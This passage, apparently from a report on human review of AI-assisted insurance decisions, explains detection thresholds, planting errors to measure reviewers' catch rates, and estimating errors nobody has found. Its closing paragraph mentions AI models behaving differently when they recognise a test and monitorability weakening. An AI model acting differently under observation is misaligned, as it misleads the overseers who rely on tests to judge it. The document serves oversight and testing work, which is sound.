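At this threshold, stopping a borderline decision has the same expected harm as passing it. If *d* = 3 and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best threshold is 1.5 when half the decisions are wrong, and she misses about 7% of errors. When only 1% are wrong, it rises to about 3.0 and she misses about half of them, even though she can tell right decisions from wrong ones just as well as before. An employee who aims only for overall accuracy should therefore let many errors through when errors are rare.

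If a missed error is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold returns to 1.5. She then catches 93% of the errors again, but she also stops about 660 of the 9,900 correct decisions. The insurer has to decide whether to pay for that extra work, and it should tell her what it decides, because asking her to "be accurate" could encourage her to miss errors.

A better test is to plant errors at a low rate during ordinary work, as airports do when they project images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags. If the insurer plants 100 errors among 10,000 decisions and the employees catch 70, the estimated catch rate is 70%, with a margin of error of about nine percentage points. Forty employees who each check 50 decisions a day would finish in a five-day week.

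The planted errors double the error rate, from 1% to about 2%, which may make employees more alert than usual. If the insurer stops planting errors after the test, the results may slightly overstate how well employees catch errors in normal work. If it keeps planting them, normal work will match the test conditions, and any extra alertness is a benefit.

### Errors that nobody planted

People plant errors they can think of, and AI systems may make different ones. McAleese and colleagues found that planted bugs were more severe and harder for people to catch than real bugs that reviewers had already found. The comparison left out real bugs that nobody had found, so it doesn't show that planted bugs are harder to catch than real ones in general.

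A test's result can depend heavily on the type of error it uses. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), the AI model Claude reviewed five short programs with textbook bugs, such as a wrong rule for leap years, and found every bug in every run. When finding the bugs required knowledge of a particular field, detection rates across several AI reviewers ranged from 0% to 100%. A tester who had planted only textbook bugs would have concluded that the review was perfect. However, the samples were tiny and the reviewers weren't people.

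Testers can make planted errors more realistic by reusing mistakes that the AI system actually made and that were discovered later, for instance through a customer's appeal. They can also estimate how many real errors remain by having two people check the same work separately. Suppose one finds 40 errors, the other finds 30, and 20 of these are the same. The second person found half of the first person's errors, so she probably found about half of all errors, which suggests a total of 60. Together they found 50, leaving about 10 undiscovered.

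This estimate assumes that every error is equally easy to find and that the two reviewers work independently. If some errors are hard for everyone to find, both reviewers will miss them and the estimate will be too low. It will also be too low if both rely on AI tools that miss the same errors, so at least one reviewer should work without such a tool.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Testers can largely avoid this when they are testing the reviewer, by giving her saved output from the model's ordinary work. Such changes in behaviour would add to a wider problem, since the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.
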